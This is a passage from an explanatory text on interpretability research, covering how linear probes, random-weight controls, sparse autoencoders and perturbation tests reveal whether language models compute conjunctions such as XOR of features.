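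A circuit can avoid the extra forgetting by learning its input weights first and then keeping them fixed, as Damian and colleagues' network does when it moves to a new task. The fly's wiring favours food odours even without experience of smell, so natural selection could similarly have adjusted the layer over many generations, while each fly's readouts learn from a nearly fixed code.

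## What a successful probe for a conjunction shows

Researchers seldom know in advance which conjunctions a trained layer has learned, so they often fit a linear probe to its activity. They train this readout on inputs labelled by whether a property is present, and keep the network fixed.

If a layer holds two features along separate directions, a linear probe can classify their AND even if no neuron has combined them, because AND is linearly separable. A successful AND probe therefore doesn't show that the network has computed the conjunction. XOR is a stronger test because it isn't linearly separable. When all four combinations of two features are equally common, a threshold on a weighted sum of the two readings gets at most 75% right, so a linear XOR probe that clearly beats 75% on new inputs shows that the network has combined the features nonlinearly.

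### XORs that nothing seems to need

Rohin Shah suggested that language models often make the XOR of two features readable even when there is no obvious reason to compute it. Marks (2024) ran experiments to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, but ended up agreeing with it.

Marks used 3,000 statements that a city is, or is not, in some country, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement therefore varied in whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. The probes read the activity of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, after layer 14, at the full stop ending each statement. Marks trained them on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. Testing on unused statements is essential because, by Cover's count, a probe with 5,120 weights can fit any labelling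 of 2,400 training statements in general position.

Probes for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" were right on nearly all the statements not used to train them. In another test, random text ended with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and probes could read the XOR of those two words just as well.

Marks found this strange for two reasons. One is that a model can hardly have a separate direction for every XOR, since even twenty features have more than a million XORs of two or more features.

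If XORs are readable, ordinary probes should also fail on new kinds of input. Suppose a probe for feature 1 trains only on inputs without feature 2. On those inputs, feature 1 and the XOR always agree, so the probe relies on both, but they always disagree when feature 2 is present. If the activity varies equally along the feature 1 and XOR directions, their contributions then cancel and the probe does no better than chance. In practice, probes often work on new kinds of input. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though truth probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

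The second problem is smaller if the XOR direction is weaker. If the activity varies half as much along it, the contributions on the original inputs are in the ratio 1 to 0.25. They add up to 1.25 in training and 0.75 after the change, so the probe keeps 60% of its margin. LLaMA's activity is consistent with a weaker XOR direction. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, which are among the directions of greatest variation, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

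### Whether a random expansion explains them

When few features are active, a wide random ReLU layer makes every pairwise AND readable, and therefore every XOR as well. The XORs readable in LLaMA could then be a by-product of passing features through wide nonlinear layers, whether or not the model uses them.

One reply to Marks tested this in a toy network of ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. XORs were readable when the input repeated a shorter list many times, but not when every entry was a separate feature. This fits the theory, because readability depends on the width of the layer relative to the number of features that vary. A thousand separate features have 499,500 pairwise products, which all add noise to one another, while twenty features repeated fifty times fill the same thousand entries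 but have only 190.

Language models carry many redundant signals, so the toy result doesn't settle whether random expansion explains successful XOR probes in them. Marks tested this more directly by shuffling the entries within each of LLaMA's weight matrices, which removes what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, but a probe for their XOR reached at most 75% accuracy. This suggests that random expansion alone doesn't explain the result in LLaMA, though shuffling may also weaken the signals for the single features, which would weaken their product even more.

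The rival explanations all give training some role:

- The model may compute some XORs because they are useful. Combining a statement with "not", for instance, is how negation works. This is harder to believe of "true" and "banana".
- Early layers may compute many combinations speculatively, since they cannot yet tell which ones later layers will need.
- The network may compute feature 1 slightly differently when feature 2 is present, for example because the same attention heads transport both. Any consistent difference is enough for a probe.
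- Many learned features may each correlate slightly with the AND of the two, so that a probe can add them up. Marks leaned towards this one, without much confidence.

XORs are also readable less often than the first experiments suggested. One commenter tested a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews as the features, and got above 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, another commenter's XOR probe exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. These are informal checks from a comment thread, but together with the results from the shuffled model, they make it unlikely that every transformer layer automatically makes every XOR readable.

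### Why XOR needs larger weights than AND

With z again +1 for a feature that is present and −1 for one that is absent,

AND = (1 + z1 + z2 + z1z2) / 4 and XOR = (1 − z1z2) / 2.

The product z1z2 is the only term in AND and XOR that a linear readout can't get from the two features separately. Its coefficient is twice as large in magnitude for XOR as for AND, so a readout for XOR needs twice the weight on whatever direction carries the product.

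The trained universal-AND network from *Compressed Computation* has four classes of neurons. If the readout has a free constant, the shortest readout weight vector for XOR in this network is about 2.0 times as long as the one for AND and 2.6 times as long as the one for a single feature. *Compressed Computation* uses the comparison with a single feature to explain why probes generalise. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so when feature 1 and the XOR fit the data equally well, the probe relies mostly on feature 1.

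This argument shows how XORs can be readable while probes still generalise, but it doesn't identify where the product comes from. A weighted sum of the two feature readings cannot supply it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked this in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m by giving probes only the readings for the single features. Conjunctions needed only a weighted sum and a threshold, XOR needed products of two readings, and the parity of three features needed products of three. Marks's linear probes read the whole activity vector, so the product must have been present elsewhere in it.

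### Readable but not used

Even a perfect XOR probe shows only that the conjunction is available. Shi and colleagues draw this conclusion from the random-layer theorem, arguing that if an untrained layer can pass the test, passing it is no evidence that a trained model relies on the function. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two ways a successful probe can mislead. The model may not use the information that the probe finds, or the probe may learn the task from its own labelled examples by picking up irrelevant correlations.

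The features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many smaller features, then ranked them by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for the same number of features that were important only for the probe and 1% for random ones.

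The XOR direction is weak, but the network may still use it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which part of a model's representation of one concept was replaced with the matching part of another's. That part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, yet the new concept then appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the representation was replaced instead.

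### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe for it, but they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features without labels. An SAE is an expansion layer attached to a model that has already been trained. Its encoder maps the model's activity to a much larger set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at once, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the original activity from them. Researchers often treat the direction formed by each latent's decoder weights as one of the model's features.

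Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described what activates each latent, and the latent's score measured how well a model could use that description to pick out the activating tokens. Latents from trained and random transformers received similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

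The similarity probably arises because the same word always starts from the same vector, even in a random transformer, so a latent can respond to one particular word and be easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones. This matches the shuffled LLaMA, in which single words remained readable but their XOR did not. Random weights seem to preserve information about individual words much better than they build useful combinations.

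*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In another, the encoder weights stayed frozen at random values while training adjusted the thresholds and the decoder. This version is a random expansion with a learned readout, as in the classical account of the cerebellum. On Gemma-2-2B, 160 of its 73,728 latents were active at a time, a coding level of about 0.2%.

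| Test | Fully trained SAE | Near-random baseline | Frozen random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Reading a named concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Editing one attribute of a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The frozen encoder scored 0.65 in a setting with more active latents, where the trained SAE scored 0.70 and guessing would give 0.50. Among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will track almost any common concept, just as some Kenyon cells happen to receive input from any given pair of odour channels.

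"Near-random" overstates how random the first version is. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training had plenty of room to change these latents. The fully frozen versions are the stricter control, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

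Shi and colleagues add further qualifications. The editing test is informative only in the layer that produced the headline result, since trained and control SAEs both scored near 0.5 in the other layers. When a probe could use five latents instead of one, the trained SAEs' advantage grew to 3–8%. On a task with known internal structure, in which GPT-2 small must identify who receives an object, SAEs with frozen random decoders gave much worse control over the model than trained ones. In models trained on chess games, SAEs reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a model with random weights.

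A geometric test also separates SAEs trained on a real model from those trained on a randomly initialised one. Borobia and colleagues compared the cross-talk between an SAE's decoder directions, under the best linear readout, with the minimum possible for that many directions. SAEs trained on the random model came within 0.7% of the minimum, about as close as random directions, while those trained on the real model were further from it in all ten pairs of layers. Learning evidently affects the directions that an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual scores rather than of SAEs in general, and Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs find learned features.

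### Conjunctions in trained language models

Word pairs are the most natural place to look for useful conjunctions, because "social security" means more than the sum of its two words. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of Pythia models that respond to particular word pairs. A single neuron usually responded to many unrelated pairs, but a small group of neurons could identify one of them. This resembles the shared codes of the random construction and of small networks trained on lists of ANDs. The neurons' responses correlate with word pairs, but this doesn't show that later layers use those responses.

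Later work tries to trace the computation. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can follow how one latent affects the next. Shi and colleagues describe an addition circuit found with transcoders, in which each sum has its own latent, like an entry in a lookup table. A latent for 6 + 9 is an AND of "one number is 6" and "the other is 9".

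This is good evidence that the model's arithmetic depends on conjunctions, but weaker evidence about the neurons that compute them. Transcoders are trained to keep few latents active, so they tend to give each sum its own latent even if the original MLP spreads every sum over many shared neurons. They also miss part of the MLP's computation. In an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence in the traced circuits passed through the error terms that make up the difference. Researchers at Anthropic judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

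Removing SAE latents and checking whether the model's behaviour changes gives more direct evidence of use, though the evidence here is for grammar rather than for specific conjunctions. About 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

### Perturbation tests for error correction

According to the theory of Hänni and colleagues, a model that computes conjunctions from other, approximate conjunctions has to remove interference along the way. It should therefore respond strongly to a change along a real feature direction and suppress changes that mix several such directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

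They rotated the activity in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much the activity in the second-to-last layer changed. Small rotations had little effect, and beyond some angle the response grew quickly. For two directions, they then measured how far they had to push towards one, the other, or a mixture. If x and y are the two components of the push, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone, the boundary follows

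x^p + y^p = 1.

With p = 2, a mixture of the two directions takes effect at the same total size as either direction alone, so the two directions have no special status in the network. With p above 2, the mixture must be larger to take effect. Features in superposition would require a response that singles out more directions than the layer has dimensions, which is impossible with p = 2.

The candidate feature directions came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The median p was 2.30 across 318 pairs of these directions in Gemma-2-9B, and 2.19 for SAE directions. Random directions, principal components and differences between unrelated prompts all had averages between 2.03 and 2.05. Gradually rotating the concept directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0.

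The effect is consistent but small. For p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions needs a push 1.05 times as large as a single direction (√2 × 2^(−1/p)). If each direction acted entirely independently, the ratio would be 1.41. The true effect may be larger, because the candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features.

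Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the flat response to small changes might come from general robustness rather than error correction. Preliminary searches for directions with the highest p also found some that did not behave like features. Their experiment tested single concepts such as gender, wealth and programming language, so it is evidence that the models meet one requirement for computing with conjunctions in several steps, but it does not show that they compute this way.

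### A test for one conjunction

In the word pair "social security", an attention layer can bring information about "social" to the position of "security", where an MLP layer can combine the two. To probe for this conjunction, the experimenter collects many sentences of four kinds, with the pair intact, with "social" replaced, with "security" replaced, and with both replaced, and records the activity at the second word. The substitutes should vary widely, because some of them also form set phrases, such as "national security".

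If the layer's activity is h0 + x1u + x2v + x1x2w, then u and v carry the two words and w carries their conjunction. Averaging the activity over each kind of sentence gives

w = h(both) − h(only "social") − h(only "security") + h(neither).

If the layer merely adds the two words' contributions, w is zero apart from noise.

The experimenter estimates w from half of the sentences. After subtracting the contributions of u and v, they check whether w distinguishes the phrase in the other half. An ordinary XOR probe should also beat 75%. Repeating the measurement just before the MLP layer shows whether an earlier layer had already computed the conjunction.

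A random-weight control runs the same procedure on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. A similar result would mean the probe had found nothing that depends on training. A second useful control tests arbitrary pairs, such as "purple security", in the trained model. If their conjunctions are just as readable as that of a meaningful phrase, the model has not singled out the meaningful phrase.

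Subtracting w from the activity for "social security" leaves h0 + u + v, which still contains both words. Suppose the model gives "benefits" a 10% probability of being the next word. If subtracting w lowers this to 3%, but subtracting a random vector of the same length leaves it near 10%, then the model uses the conjunction for this prediction. Adding w to the activity for a sentence about "better security" should make "benefits" more likely.

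**Effect on later layers.** Suppose a later layer has a feature for pensions and welfare, which becomes weaker when w is missing. The experimenter can leave w out but restore that feature to its original strength. If the probability of "benefits" recovers fully, the conjunction acts mainly through this feature, and if it recovers only partly, the conjunction also acts through other routes. Rotating the activity towards w, towards another feature and towards mixtures of the two would show whether later layers respond to the conjunction as a feature in its own right, with p above 2.

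If removing w changes nothing, the model may still use the conjunction, because another layer could hold a second copy. The experimenter should remove the conjunction from every layer where the probe succeeds before concluding that the model does not use it.
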